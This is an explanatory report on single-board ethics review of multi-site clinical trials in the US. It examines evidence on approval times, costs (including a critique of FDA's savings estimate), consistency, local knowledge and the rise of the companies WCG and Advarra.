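For federally funded studies, the main check on the applicant's choice of board is that the funder must accept it. NIH uses this power lightly, asking grant applicants for little more than the board's name. It could do more without a new regulation, because the Common Rule already allows the funding agency to pick the board itself. FDA's proposal would give no public body that power over privately funded trials.

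## Has single-board review made studies start sooner or cost less?

Once a single board has approved a study's protocol, it usually approves each additional hospital within about two weeks. It is much less clear that whole trials start sooner, because hospitals often spend months getting ready for that short review and still have to do their own checks. The evidence on cost is even weaker, and the arithmetic behind the largest estimate of savings, FDA's, is doubtful.

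### A ten-site trial, step by step

Suppose the cardiologist who was testing a blood-pressure drug at one hospital wins a larger NIH grant to test it at ten. She now needs one board willing to review for all ten, and her own university's board may not have the staff. If she uses an outside board, she needs a quote in time for her grant budget. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* (Johnson, Singleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that boards commonly charge for reviewing the protocol and add a fee for each site.

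The other nine hospitals then have to agree to rely on that board. Lawyers used to negotiate many of these reliance agreements one study at a time. NIH paid for a national alternative, the SMART IRB agreement, which drew on comments from 115 institutions and opened to members in 2016. *The SMART IRB platform* (Cobb, Witte and colleagues, 2019) describes the agreement as a treaty among its members. An institution signs once and can then review studies for any other member or rely on that member's review. To join, an institution with its own board must have assessed the quality of its protections for research participants within the past five years, or have begun to. The drafters hoped this would build trust, since any member with a board might review for the others. More than 1,300 institutions have joined, according to *Ten years of Central IRB review* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues,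 2026).

Members don't have to use the agreement for any particular study. When they do, they still settle a few terms, such as who will rule on the use of private health records and who will report serious problems to the government. They can do this on IREx, a website that Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs with NIH funding. Serdoz, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)*, found that hospitals typically accept a study's terms within two days of opening it on the site. These agreements now take members little time, though many people had expected them to be one of the biggest obstacles to single-board review.

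Meanwhile, the board reviews the main protocol and the cardiologist's own hospital, much as it would review any single-site trial. Once it approves them, her team sends the protocol and consent form to the other nine hospitals.

Each of those hospitals has to give the board its local context, meaning facts about the site that could affect approval. IREx collects these in three parts. The hospital fills in a profile once, with details such as state law and the age at which patients can consent for themselves. For every new study, its research office reports on conflicts of interest and staff training, and the local researcher explains where the hospital will depart from the protocol. The cardiologist's team gathers and submits all this, and the board decides whether to add the hospital, often by expedited review.

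Even then, the hospital has to finish its own checks before it can enrol anyone, as it did before the mandate.

The table counts the main tasks, assuming that the cardiologist's own university provides the single board.

| Task in a ten-site trial | Ten local boards | One board |
|---|---|---|
| Full ethical review of the protocol | 10 | 1 |
| Decision to rely on an outside board | 0 | 9 |
| Shorter review to add a site to the approved study | 0 | 9 |
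| Hospital's own checks, such as contracts and radiation safety | 10 sets | 10 sets |
| Review of a later change to the whole protocol | 10 | 1 |

The saving in the last row can recur throughout the trial. Most evaluations don't measure it because they stop when a site gets its approval or enrols its first patient.

Researchers can also get confused when they have to satisfy two offices. Serdoz and colleagues had heard of some who went straight to the single board without telling their own hospital, and of others who started their study as soon as the hospital had filed its information, unaware that the board still had to approve the site. This is more serious than a delay because starting without approval breaks federal rules.

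### Where the months go

IREx has the largest set of timings. Its boards took a median of 33 days to approve a study's lead site (343 approvals) and a median of 12 days to approve each later site (1,718 approvals). But in 2020 a median of 108 days passed between the lead site's approval and a later site's application to the board.

The hospitals' research offices took about 17 of those days to document their local review, and the lead teams took about 16 to prepare the application. Serdoz and colleagues suspect that local researchers spent much of the remaining time finding out how their hospital handles an outside board, then preparing the required paperwork.

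Adding the three medians gives about 150 days from the lead site's application to a later site's approval. The board's reviews take 45 of those days. The total is rough, because the medians come from different groups of studies and medians of separate steps don't add up exactly. Still, most of the wait would remain even if the board's reviews took no time.

Ten local boards can all review a trial at the same time. Under a single board, later hospitals often wait for the main approval before they prepare their own applications. Replacing ten full reviews with one saves a lot of reviewing, but work that hospitals used to do in parallel may then happen in sequence. Whether the trial starts sooner depends on how long the slowest local board would have taken, which varied enormously before the mandate.

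Preparation was also the slowest part of the process in the Trial Innovation Network, which NIH set up to find better ways of running trials. The network's three boards, at Johns Hopkins, Utah and Vanderbilt, have supported more than 70 multi-site studies. In 2018 a median of 147 days passed between inviting a site to rely on the board and receiving its application. By 2021 this had fallen to 95. The boards' median time to review the main protocol and lead site ranged from 56 to 77.5 days over five years, and they approved later sites in an average of 12 to 14 days.

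These figures do not independently confirm the IREx results, because the network runs its studies through IREx and the IREx data include those studies. The people reporting the figures also run the boards or built the website.

Johnson and colleagues credit the fall from 147 days to 95 to a standard process that hospitals gradually learned. That is believable, but hospitals getting better at single-board review doesn't show that it is faster than what it replaced. Experience can also shorten delays under local review. *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* reports on *MI-Plus*, an earlier VA study at 48 facilities that relied on dozens of local boards throughout. Its median time to get a facility's approval fell from 255 days to 94 between two phases of recruitment, a 63% drop compared with the network's 35%. The team attributed this mainly to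 hiring an experienced coordinator.

### Comparisons with local review

The comparison closest to a direct test took place inside INVESTED, a trial of two flu vaccines. Thirteen sites volunteered to use an early version of SMART IRB, and one site kept its own review. *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model* gives these average times:

| | 13 sites using the single board | One site using its own board | Published averages |
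|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 81 days | 121 days | 103 days |
| First enrolment | 126 days | 149 days | 169 days |

Data from one hospital cannot show how long local review usually takes, and the published averages come from other trials. The 13 volunteers may have been unusually well organised or keen to make the new system work. The evaluation acknowledges that it had few sites and no control group.

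The single board's advantage also shrank, from 40 days at approval to 23 days when sites enrolled their first patient. If both measurements started from the same point, the sites using the single board took 45 days from approval to first patient, while the other site took 28. The single-board sites may have postponed some of their own checks until the board had finished, but with only one site for comparison, the difference could easily be chance.

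When FDA proposed requiring a single board, it cited another randomised trial, in which a single board took a median of 27 days to give approval and local boards took 66. The difference is large, but it too comes from one trial.

More research exists on the National Cancer Institute's central board, which began reviewing the institute's large treatment trials in 2001. NIH's *Centralized Review Process Markedly Expedites Approval of Cancer Clinical Trials* (2009) reports that health economist Todd Wagner and colleagues found that using the board helped trials start just over a month sooner on average. The institute was still encouraging hospitals to use the board, so those already using it had probably chosen to, and they may have been quicker anyway. *Meeting the Challenge* (2018), published the year NIH's mandate took effect, described the data comparing single and local boards as still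 limited and gave this as one reason some institutions distrusted the new approach.

SACHRP's objection applies here too, since this is a permanent board that already knows its hospitals.

*Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* (Hunter, Willson and colleagues, 2024) describes a small company's test of a monitoring device for children at four hospitals. It reports that the shared board took 42 weeks to approve the first hospital and then about four weeks for each of the others. The paper compares those four weeks with an average of 14 weeks for local board processing at the same hospitals, and concludes that shared review is faster.

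But the 14 weeks of local processing seem to have come on top of the shared review. One shared approval took 42 weeks and three took about four weeks each, for an average of 13.5 weeks. Adding the 14 weeks gives 27.5 weeks, close to the 6.5 months that the paper reports for the two steps together. If so, these hospitals kept much of the local delay and added the wait for shared review.

Ethical review was not the slowest part of that trial either. Contract negotiations took an average of 41 weeks and budget negotiations 36, partly overlapping with the board's work. HHS pointed to the same two obstacles in its 2026 plan. The National Cancer Institute recommends opening a trial site within 90 days, but HHS cited data showing that some trials take well over 160 days.

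### Ten years with one board

StrokeNet, an NIH network for stroke trials, uses one ethics board, so hospitals do not have to deal with a different board for every study. The board, at the University of Cincinnati, approved its first study in 2014 and has since approved 13 main trials. More than 800 research sites have signed its reliance agreement.

Signing went quickly at first. The 25 regional centres took a median of 30 days to complete the agreement, and the first 161 hospitals and other trial sites took a median of 27. In 2022 the network set out to replace the agreement before it expired and contacted 371 sites. Although 247 of them had already joined SMART IRB, sites took more than 100 days on average to approve the new arrangement. The earlier figures are medians and this one is an average, so a few very slow sites could explain part of the difference. Linke and colleagues also blame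 out-of-date contact details and a lack of urgency, because the old agreements still had months to run.

The board's capacity also became a problem. It is part of a public university and struggles to hire quickly when work increases. A single board that falls behind can hold up every site at once, so in 2020 StrokeNet added an independent board, which now oversees four main trials and one smaller study.

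Central review also gave the board some work that hospitals could do better themselves. Linke and colleagues looked at ten sites in one trial and found that 29 of the 48 changes the board had approved concerned only local staff. The board now leaves hospitals to check most of their own staff and approves only lead investigators and people with a declared conflict of interest.

Linke and colleagues consider the board a success and say it has become more efficient, but they acknowledge that it may approve protocols more slowly than independent boards do. They have not yet analysed how long individual sites wait. After ten years, StrokeNet has shown that a university board can serve a large network, but it has not shown that its trials start sooner than they would have with local review.

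### Why the work moved to the lead team

In March 2022 the leaders of SMART IRB held a half-day online workshop to find out why single-board review was still difficult. The 63 invited guests came from 47 institutions, as well as funders, regulators, independent boards and an accrediting body. They and 14 SMART IRB staff split into groups of 10 to 12, spent 90 minutes identifying the main problems, then compared their answers.

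*Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports that almost everyone at a workshop named the new duties of research teams as a major obstacle. A workshop like this cannot measure how common a problem is, and because the organisers invited leaders in research protection, many participants were probably not on research teams themselves. But other evidence supports their account.

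Under single-board review, researchers at nine of the cardiologist's ten hospitals deal with an unfamiliar board instead of a local one whose staff and forms they know. If the board has a question about one site, it often asks her team, which asks the local researcher, who may have to ask the hospital's research office, and the answer comes back the same way. Her team also has to make sure that every site follows the board's procedures, and each additional site adds work.

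StrokeNet designed its review process to address this problem. Staff at its coordinating centre enter documents into the Cincinnati board's computer system, so researchers elsewhere do not need access to it or training in it. Each study has a project manager, and the network's grant pays for a full-time go-between at the board. The Trial Innovation Network also has specialist staff. Johnson and colleagues saw a measurable improvement when lead teams went through the process a second time.

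Most of the encouraging figures come from networks with paid coordinators. A researcher running one trial doesn't have that support. By the time she learns the process, her trial may no longer need it, and her next study may use another board with different rules. The figures therefore probably overstate how well single-board review works for an ordinary research team.

Some teams also start planning too late. Many investigators do not know about the requirement, or assume that their own university's board will review the study for all sites. Workshop participants thought NIH had made this worse when it stopped asking for a single-board plan in the grant application, because applicants could now put off the question until just before the award.

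Hospitals that rely on an outside board create more work by continuing to review studies themselves. They have good reasons to look at a study, because they remain responsible for what happens to their patients and need to know whether the pharmacy can handle the drug and whether the researcher is competent. Many also use their own board's computer system to send studies to the radiation committee and other offices, so a researcher may have to fill in the local board's form just to reach those offices.

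But participants said that many hospitals go much further, and some recheck every federal approval criterion. *ACTIV trials*, an account of a group of COVID-19 treatment trials, reports that many US sites also required local board review in addition to the single board's, even though speed was essential. StrokeNet eventually sent hospitals a memo explaining that their boards should not repeat the full review.

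The workshop's main remedy was for institutions to employ specialists to handle outside reviews for many research teams. This makes sense because someone who does this every week will remember the process. Participants also wanted a shared computer system and more uniform procedures. A SMART IRB committee had already recommended common procedures, but Green and colleagues found organisations reluctant to change their own.

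### Does it cost less?

Researchers have studied the cost of single-board review less than the time it takes. In the INVESTED trial, single-board review cost more than the estimated cost of local review. The evaluators had to use estimates because nobody had established what local review normally cost.

Wagner's study of the cancer board found that it saved $717 per initial review, split about evenly between researchers' time and local board staff's time. Running the board cost more than this saved, leaving the National Cancer Institute with a net cost of $55,000 a month, according to an NIH announcement reprinted by Technology Networks. NIH added that the board could save money if more hospitals used it. At $717 each, about 77 more initial reviews a month would cover the net cost, assuming they added nothing to the board's expenses.

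University boards now face similar start-up costs. Johnson and colleagues list new computer systems, more staff and board members, and the coordinators that lead teams have to hire. They found no good records of these expenses and no comparison with the cost of local review. In a ten-hospital study, some of the apparent saving may be costs that have moved from the other nine hospitals' budgets to the lead hospital's grant.

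FDA's estimate for its proposed rule, $453 million a year in savings against $78 million in costs (in 2017 dollars), is far more optimistic. FDA had no direct measurements, so it built the estimate in steps:

1. It assumed that 2,520 boards each meet 14.6 times a year and spend 40 hours on the work of each meeting.
2. It priced each hour at about $1,640, the combined hourly cost of a typical board's 13 or so members and staff.
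3. It assumed that 22% of the work concerns multi-site studies, which gives a current cost of about $531 million a year.
4. It subtracted the $78 million cost of the new system, leaving $453 million.

The second step appears to contain an error. FDA describes the 40 hours as the *combined* time of all the members, but then multiplies it by the hourly cost of the whole board, which counts each member's time about 13 times. If 40 hours is the combined total, the current cost falls from $531 million to about $41 million. The new system would cost $78 million, so the rule would increase costs.

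FDA checked its figure another way, by applying an estimate of the median medical school board's cost, about $942,000 a year, to all 2,520 boards. This gave a similar total of $522 million, but it assumes that every board in the country costs as much as a medical school's. FDA expected the rule to apply to about 660 new trials a year, so a current cost of $531 million would mean that boards spend around $800,000 on each trial, which seems very high.

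Other assumptions inflate the savings. The $78 million covers new tasks such as agreements and notifications, but leaves out the ordinary review the remaining board must still do. The 22% is the midpoint of a range from a survey published in 2007, before federal rules moved many multi-site studies to single boards, so FDA may have counted savings that have already happened. FDA also allowed only an hour a year per trial for hospitals that keep reviewing studies themselves, and expected four-fifths of these reviews to disappear by the fifth year, which looks optimistic given the workshop's account.

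FDA's reported net saving of $376 million is too low by its own figures, because the agency subtracted the $78 million twice. It also could not put a value on starting trials earlier, which might be worth more to a drug company than all the board's fees. The rule could still be worthwhile, but FDA's figures do not establish that it would save money. The agency acknowledged that it lacked data and asked for comments on most of its assumptions.

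### Why nobody has settled the question

In 2018 NIH sought a plan for evaluating its policy. The resulting *Evaluation Framework for the NIH Single IRB Policy* (Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, 2019) concluded that a definitive evaluation was not feasible. Nobody had measured how efficient boards were before the policy. Many institutions had already begun using single boards, because of their funders or to prepare for the new rules, so it would be hard to say what the policy had changed. There was also no complete list of the boards doing this work.

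Existing studies also measured time from different starting points. The Trial Innovation Network counts from the day it invites a site, IREx from the lead site's approval, and Hunter and colleagues from the company's first contact with a hospital. A board can look fast or slow depending on which is used. The figure of 12 days for reviewing a later site is accurate, but it leaves out the 108 days before that review.

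The team recommended that NIH agree on standard definitions, test them in a pilot and then survey institutions every year. The survey would also cover the time spent on agreements and communication between sites. In June 2026, seven years after the evaluation plan, HHS announced that NIH would ask for information on how to measure the progress of clinical trials, and would improve and expand SMART IRB.

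Johnson and colleagues add that speed should not be the only test. A board could approve sites faster by reviewing applications less carefully. But the evaluation team found little agreement on how to measure the quality of a review, so most studies measure how long it takes.

### Should small studies be exempt?

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the federal requirement might apply only to studies with more sites, for example five or more instead of two or more. FDA asked about exempting studies with five or fewer sites. A study with exactly five sites would therefore need a single board under Johnson and colleagues' example but not under FDA's exemption.

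Whether single-board review saves work depends partly on the number of sites. Suppose a local review takes *L* hours of work, setting up single-board review takes *F* hours, and adding each further site takes *r* hours. For *n* sites, local review takes *nL* hours and single-board review takes *F* + *L* + (*n* − 1)*r* hours, so the single board saves work only if (*n* − 1)(*L* − *r*) is greater than *F*.

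As an invented example, suppose an ethics review takes 30 hours. Local review repeats it at every site. Single-board review does it once, but adds 60 hours of setup and 15 hours for each site after the first. A two-site study would then take 60 hours under local review and 105 under a single board. At five sites both would take 150 hours, and at ten the single board would save 75.

But if a local review takes only 10 hours, single-board review takes more work no matter how many sites join, and each extra site widens the gap. This could easily happen with simple, low-risk studies. Workshop participants said that most institutions approve studies eligible for expedited review in under two weeks, and that arranging single-board review often takes more work than getting every local approval. A five-site threshold would not help a 40-hospital survey of nurses, so an exemption for low-risk studies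 might remove more pointless work than one for studies with few sites.

These calculations also leave out the conflicting changes and unshared findings that an exemption would bring back. The right threshold will probably change. If hospitals get faster at relying on outside boards, as the Trial Innovation Network's sites did, single-board review will become worthwhile for smaller studies, and a five-site threshold could soon be too high.

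## Are decisions more consistent, and what happens to local knowledge?

Supporters of the mandate wanted consistency as well as speed, because local boards had often made conflicting decisions about the same protocol. Consistency can mean that every site in a study works under the same terms, that different boards treat similar studies alike, or that one board judges the same way from year to year. Single-board review mostly gives the sites in a study the same terms, but it doesn't by itself make different boards agree or keep one board's judgement steady.

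Single IRB review also moves the decision away from people who know the hospital and its patients. This probably matters little for many drug trials, but in some kinds of research, local knowledge can change whether the study is acceptable.

### Who gets the same answer?

One of the 16 boards in the ventilation trial waived consent and the rest did not. A single board would normally have set one rule for all 16 hospitals. *Single IRB Concerns Include IT Limitations, Process Variations* (2022) describes interviews with 34 people about single-board review of FDA-regulated studies, and consistency was among the benefits they named. These are the interviewees' impressions, and nobody appears to have repeated the ventilation trial's comparison of consent forms under a single board.

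Some differences between sites remain under a single board. In its early years, the National Cancer Institute's central board let hospitals change the standard wording of study documents to satisfy them. An audit later found that most of the changes were unnecessary, according to HHS's summary of a 2020 workshop. Other boards have been stricter. The University of Rochester told the workshop that it had been forced to either accept a board's standard wording on compensation for injuries or stay out of the study.

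Agreement between boards is a separate matter. Suppose two similar trials each run at hospitals A and B, and both research teams want to get consent by telephone. Hospital A's board would allow this, but hospital B's would not. In the second row of the table, A's board reviews trial 1 for both hospitals, and B's board reviews trial 2 for both.

| | Trial 1 at A | Trial 1 at B | Trial 2 at A | Trial 2 at B |
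|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital's board reviews both trials | Allowed | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| One board reviews each trial | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

Under local review, each hospital applies one rule to all its trials, so each trial runs differently at the two hospitals. Single-board review makes each trial follow the same rule at both, but the two boards still disagree as much as before, so patients on the same ward can join similar trials on different terms.

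The most direct evidence of such disagreement is still Goldman and Katz's experiment from 1982. More recent evidence is mixed and mostly concerns emergency research. Eleven board members interviewed for *Exception From Informed Consent* (2020) described similar approaches to reviewing such research. But *A comprehensive systematic review of stakeholder attitudes to alternatives*, which covers emergency and intensive care research with children, found that boards varied in how much public consultation they required. These findings are compatible, since boards with similar approaches can still reach different decisions. If a few boards came to review most studies, similar trials would more often go to the same board, so decisions would become more consistent even if no board changed how it reviews studies.

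A board's decisions may also drift as its members change. For *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 people, most of them leaders of local boards. They thought the quality of central boards varied widely with their membership. The same is presumably true of local boards. The cancer institute's board now takes on new members once a year and trains them as a group. It also has a tool that codes each change the board demands, to check whether the demand follows from the federal criteria. Records like these could show whether a board asks for the same things as it did five years ago, though consistent decisions can still be wrong.

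### When local knowledge changes the answer

For *Local Knowledge and Single IRBs for Multisite Studies* (2019), Klitzman, Pivovarova and colleagues interviewed 103 people at 20 boards that review for other institutions. Many thought the concern about local knowledge was exaggerated. One chair suspected local boards of protecting their own authority, and said that now "everybody has the same Starbucks". Others gave examples of facts a distant board could miss. A payment of $100 means little in the San Francisco Bay Area but might persuade a poor patient in Mississippi to take a risk. One drug study required a high-fat diet with no fish, and many participants were Catholics who would not eat meat on Fridays.

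In the 2011 interviews, people at local boards mostly defended local review, so each group tended to favour the system it worked in. The four largest for-profit boards did not take part in the 2019 study. The interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

Adapting a study to each site can also be challenged on ethical grounds. A patient advocate who worked on *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States* believed that few local differences, if any, justify treating patients differently, and that doing so may be unethical. This is a good argument against differences that reflect a board's habits, but it is weaker when the sites themselves differ, as in the cases below.

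State laws differ on when young people can consent for themselves and on research with fetal tissue or stored samples. A board can usually handle these differences easily once someone has pointed them out. For example, it can require researchers at a California site to attach the state's bill of rights for research participants to the consent form.

Emily Chi Fogler, a lawyer who spoke at the HHS workshop, described three arrangements for finding the relevant law. The hospital can send someone to advise the board during its review, which takes the most effort but carries the least risk. Or the hospital can work out what the law requires and tell the board. The third option is for the board to research every state's law itself, which is realistic only if it has the staff. Under any of these arrangements, a hospital with a legal duty still answers to the authorities if the board fails to carry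 it out.

Many trials compare a new treatment with usual care, which can differ between hospitals. Suppose the new treatment causes serious complications in 4% of patients, while usual care causes them in 2% at hospital A and 6% at hospital B. If each participant has an equal chance of getting either treatment, joining the trial raises a patient's average risk from 2% to 3% at A but lowers it from 6% to 5% at B. A consent form that accurately describes this change in risk for one hospital would therefore mislead patients at the other.

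The Trial Innovation Network's boards ran into this problem in several studies and had to weigh risks and benefits separately for different sites. Johnson and colleagues report that the protocols generally did not mention the differences, so the boards often discovered them by chance while talking to hospital staff. The boards now add questions specific to each study. Jonathan Green, who heads the office that oversees research on people at NIH's own facilities, told the HHS workshop that boards struggle to establish what usual care is even at their own hospital. He wants every board, local or single, to require data on usual care from each site.

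Some treatments work only if they begin while the patient is unconscious and before anyone can reach the family. Since 1996, federal rules have allowed trials of such treatments without prior consent under certain conditions. *Exceptions to the rule of informed consent for research with an intervention* explains that researchers must first consult the community the patients will come from, and that the board must take the community's views into account. Researchers must also publicise the trial before it starts and after it ends.

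A single board in another state cannot easily do this itself. *An Approach to Reviewing Local Context for Exception from Informed Consent Trials* (Johnson, Rigtrup and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Utah's board divides the work. The lead team writes a general plan for consultation. Each site adapts the plan and describes its community, including the main languages and religions and any recent local tragedy that calls for extra sensitivity. The hospital then picks a reviewer who knows the area to advise on whether the plan would reach the right people, but Utah's board makes the decision.

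Consultation still takes place separately in each city. In the PediDOSE trial, ambulance crews in 20 US cities are testing a simpler way to choose the dose of a seizure drug for children. In *Methodology for the Pediatric Dose Optimization for Seizures in Emergency Medical Services*, Shah, Adelgais and colleagues (2025) explain that they expected some cities to finish consulting later than others, so they changed the timetable to give ten of the sites four months without enrolment.

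Local consultation can also achieve very little. The systematic review of research with children describes a study in which nobody came to a quarter of the focus groups, and only 5% of participants had heard of the study through the consultation or publicity. Moving the final decision to another state would not have made that consultation much less effective.

In 2015, NIH funded a direct test of the question. The researchers planned to compare local boards with a simulated central board reviewing the same real trial, according to Grantome's *Central IRB review of local context in emergency research*. In *Local context review by single institutional review boards*, Morain, Bollinger and colleagues (2024) still described it as unclear whether single boards can identify and deal with local concerns.

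When a study of children carries more than minimal risk, the board generally has to decide whether the likely benefit to the child justifies the risk. It also has to decide when researchers need the child's agreement (assent) as well as a parent's permission. Boards define assent differently, and a board that rarely sees a procedure may consider it more dangerous than a children's hospital would. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia complained to HHS that some of the single boards proposed to it had little or no discernible experience with research on children.

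Hu, Holl and Raval started a trial at 18 children's hospitals in 2019, which they describe in *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate* (2022). None of the hospitals would act as the single board, including the lead investigator's own. Commercial boards quoted between $85,000 and $140,000. After the team hired one, many of the hospitals still insisted on reviewing the protocol themselves, and approval took months longer than planned. One team's experience cannot show how common these problems are, but it suggests that requiring a single board does not guarantee that a suitable one will be available.

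### How the information goes missing

Boards collect most local information through forms. SMART IRB suggested one with just three questions, about state laws, cultural differences in the local population, and whether people become legal adults at 18. Others are longer, such as LRH's *IRB Checklist Local Context Review* (2025), a hospital board's form that also covers who will obtain consent and where, and whether staff will open medical records before patients have agreed. Some boards appoint a contact person for each site, and staff at one board told Klitzman and colleagues that they look up clinics on online maps.

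A form works only if the board knows what to ask and the hospital knows what to answer. According to Green and colleagues, boards sometimes fail to ask for important information, and hospitals sometimes fail to provide it. As a result, a board may approve a study that breaks state law, or accept a treatment as standard at a hospital where it is unusual. One chair also said that a few sites regularly send comments, while the board rarely hears from others.

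Knowledge about the researchers themselves is the hardest to pass on. A chair of a university board told Klitzman and colleagues about a mental "turkey list" of investigators who were clueless or took shortcuts, and said that none of this reaches an outside board. Klitzman and colleagues suggest asking hospitals directly about a researcher's workload and any concerns not formally recorded. Hospitals can easily answer the workload question, but they may not want to send another institution a written, unproven suspicion about a colleague. An outside board also has an advantage, because investigators find it harder to pressure people they do not know.

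Morain and colleagues asked a panel of experts about local knowledge in several rounds, showing them the group's earlier answers before they answered again. Of the 20 who completed the second round, 16 thought current methods dealt adequately with state and local law, 14 with the features of institutions, 12 with researchers, and nine with the local population. They were most confident about facts that someone can look up. Despite their doubts about the rest, only seven wanted to exempt emergency research without consent from the single-board requirement.

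### When a researcher breaks the rules

Suppose a nurse at one of the cardiologist's ten hospitals enrols three patients using an outdated consent form. The single board can demand corrections or suspend the trial at that hospital. Because the board's authority covers only the study, the hospital has to handle any discipline of the nurse or the local investigator.

Participants in SMART IRB's 2022 workshop called this one of the most challenging parts of relying on an outside board. Boards define violations differently and have different thresholds for calling one serious. One might treat the three forms as a paperwork error, while another might report them to the federal authorities. The hospital may then have to act on the outside board's finding without seeing all the evidence. Boards also have difficulty when hospitals do not answer their questions, as some do not.

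Single-board review also changes who can notice a pattern of mistakes. If an investigator runs five trials under five boards and makes one small mistake in each, every board sees a single lapse. A local board that reviewed all five would have noticed that the investigator was careless. The hospital can still notice this if it tracks the five boards' reports. On the other hand, if staff at several hospitals make the same mistake in one trial, separate local boards would each see one careless site. A single board can see that the mistake is shared, which probably means that the protocol is confusing.

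### When the board makes the mistake

If a single board approves a consent form that understates a risk, patients at all ten hospitals will read it. The error can also be harder to notice than under local review, because no hospital has a better form to compare it with.

Hospital staff may notice the problem when they check the protocol, but a second check adds little if the second reviewer relies on the first. Sarah Edwards, a bioethicist at University College London, told the HHS workshop about a British drug trial in which six volunteers nearly died. She said the ethics committee had assumed there were no serious risks because the regulator had approved the trial. The committee then changed the consent form in a way that made the risks harder to understand.

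A single board can correct a mistake at every site at once. In the research that FDA cited, paused cancer trials reopened about 38 days sooner on average with the central board than with local boards. Those trials had stopped enrolling, so the wait delayed research more than it endangered patients. In a trial that keeps enrolling, a similar difference would mean that patients were given a misleading consent form for about 38 fewer days. But that gain disappears if the mistake goes unnoticed for 38 days longer. Fast approval also matters less for immediate dangers, which researchers may remove without waiting for a board.

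Noticing a problem quickly therefore matters at least as much as the board acting on it quickly. A hospital pharmacist who spots a dangerous dose now has one board to tell, and that board can change the dose at all ten hospitals. But Hu and colleagues point out that if the board disagrees, there is no formal process for settling the dispute. The hospital can negotiate or withdraw, and if it withdraws, the trial can continue at the other nine, much as trials used to when a worried local board pulled out.

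## How did two companies come to dominate independent review of drug studies?

In 2021 two companies, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 44% of the research in FDA's data on investigational drugs. They grew through mergers and purchases of other independent boards, while drug companies were running more trials and wanted faster approvals. The single-board rules probably brought them more work from universities. But the mergers started about ten years before those rules took effect, and most of the drug research that independent boards review involves commercial products, usually in industry trials that the rules don't cover.

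### From doctors' offices to hospitals

The first independent board opened in 1968, according to two sources that GAO cites. It had few potential customers because FDA at the time required board review only if an institution had accepted responsibility for the research or if the subjects lived in a mental health facility.

The 1981 rule changed this by extending board review to private doctors' offices. FDA suggested that these doctors use an existing board, a board created by the sponsor, or one run by an organization such as a community hospital or non-profit group. The agency later said that independent boards had multiplied in response.

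Hospitals had their own boards and less reason to use outside ones. After FDA recommended single-board review in 2006, sponsors often chose independent boards because those boards had more staff for the job. But hospitals feared being blamed for an outside board's mistakes. In 2009 OHRP asked for comments on holding the boards themselves accountable. In a May 2010 letter, it told Carolinas Medical Center that a hospital would not be liable if an outside board broke the Common Rule. Two experts and three boards told GAO that such assurances made institutions more willing to hand over reviews to outside boards.

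These changes made independent boards easier to use, but much of the demand for them came from the growth of industry research. In the 1980s company-funded trials began to grow faster than federal research funding. Around 1989 drug companies' spending on clinical trials overtook NIH's entire budget. Since the early 1990s the number of industry-funded trials has grown faster than the number funded by NIH. This growth would have brought independent boards more business even if federal policy had stayed the same after 1981.

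GAO names industry funding, federal policy and private investment as the main causes of the boards' growth. It relied on interviews and published documents, so it could not measure how much each contributed.

### How big is their share?

FDA's data come from a form on which investigators name the board that reviewed their study. GAO sorted these boards by type. Independent boards' share of the research rose from 25% in 2012 to 41% in 2020 and 48% in 2021. University boards reviewed the largest share every year through 2020, but their share fell from 48% that year to 42% in 2021.

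Independent boards had about 48% of the research in the data in 2021, and WCG and Advarra accounted for about 92% of that share. The two companies therefore had about 44% of all the research in the data (0.92 × 0.48 ≈ 0.44), while all the other independent boards together had about 4%.

These figures have several weaknesses:

- **Investigators report voluntarily.** If those who use independent boards are more likely to send in the information, the boards' share will look too large.
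- **The data cover only some research.** They include drugs and biologics (medicines made from living things) that one FDA centre regulates. They leave out medical devices, as well as the surveys and behavioural studies that university boards often review. The two companies' share of all research on people is probably much smaller than 44%.
- **The pandemic may have distorted 2020 and 2021.** FDA officials pointed out that universities and hospitals had restricted their research. If the two companies also held 92% of the independent share in 2020, they reviewed about 38% of the total that year.

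The long-term rise is more reliable than the exact figure for 2021. GAO repeated its analysis, weighting every drug application equally so that a few very large trials could not determine the result. Independent boards' share still rose, from 28% in 2012 to 53% in 2021.

WCG's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2021), a prospectus for a planned sale of shares, gives a much larger number, stating that the company supported about 90% of the world's clinical trials in 2019 and 2020. This is management's own estimate, and it appears to count trials that used any of WCG's services, including software and patient recruitment, so it does not mean that WCG's board reviewed 90% of trials.

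### What do the boards compete on?

Speed is one of their main selling points. GAO asked a few boards how long they took after receiving a study:

| | Independent boards | Institutional boards |
|---|---|---|
| Until the first review | About 1 week (four boards) | About 3 to 8 weeks (three boards) |
| Until final approval | About 3 weeks (two boards) | About 18 weeks (two boards) |

Two boards of each kind cannot represent the whole country, and 18 weeks seems unusually slow. *Profile of Institutional Review Board Characteristics* (Berry, Khodyakov and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger survey of 263 government, hospital and university boards. According to GAO, studies that needed full-board review took an average of about 44 days at university boards and 25 days at government boards. The survey gave no average for independent boards. But if GAO's figure of three weeks is typical of them,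 university boards take about twice as long as independent boards, not six times, and government boards are almost as fast as independent ones.

Some of the difference in speed could also come from the studies themselves, since the boards may review different kinds. One hospital board told GAO that it may send later-stage trials to independent boards but keep its own researchers' studies. Several professional editors have probably worked on a company's protocol before a board sees it, while a professor's first draft may need more work.

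The companies' own claims are more dramatic. WCG told investors that reviews of multi-site trials used to take four to six months and now took eight days. The four-to-six-month figure is management's estimate for the old system, so the comparison doesn't show that WCG's board works 15 or 20 times faster than a university's. In a sales sheet two years later, WCG (2023) promised to cut 45 to 60 days from the time a trial spends on board approval, a much smaller saving. On its website in 2026, WCG advertised full-board decisions 20% ahead of its target time.

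The large companies also compete on the number of hospitals they can reach. WCG had contracts with about 215 institutions in 2012 and 3,300 by 2021, so a sponsor that hires WCG can expect most of its trial sites to have an agreement already. A new board would need years to sign that many contracts one by one, although the SMART IRB agreement can make this easier.

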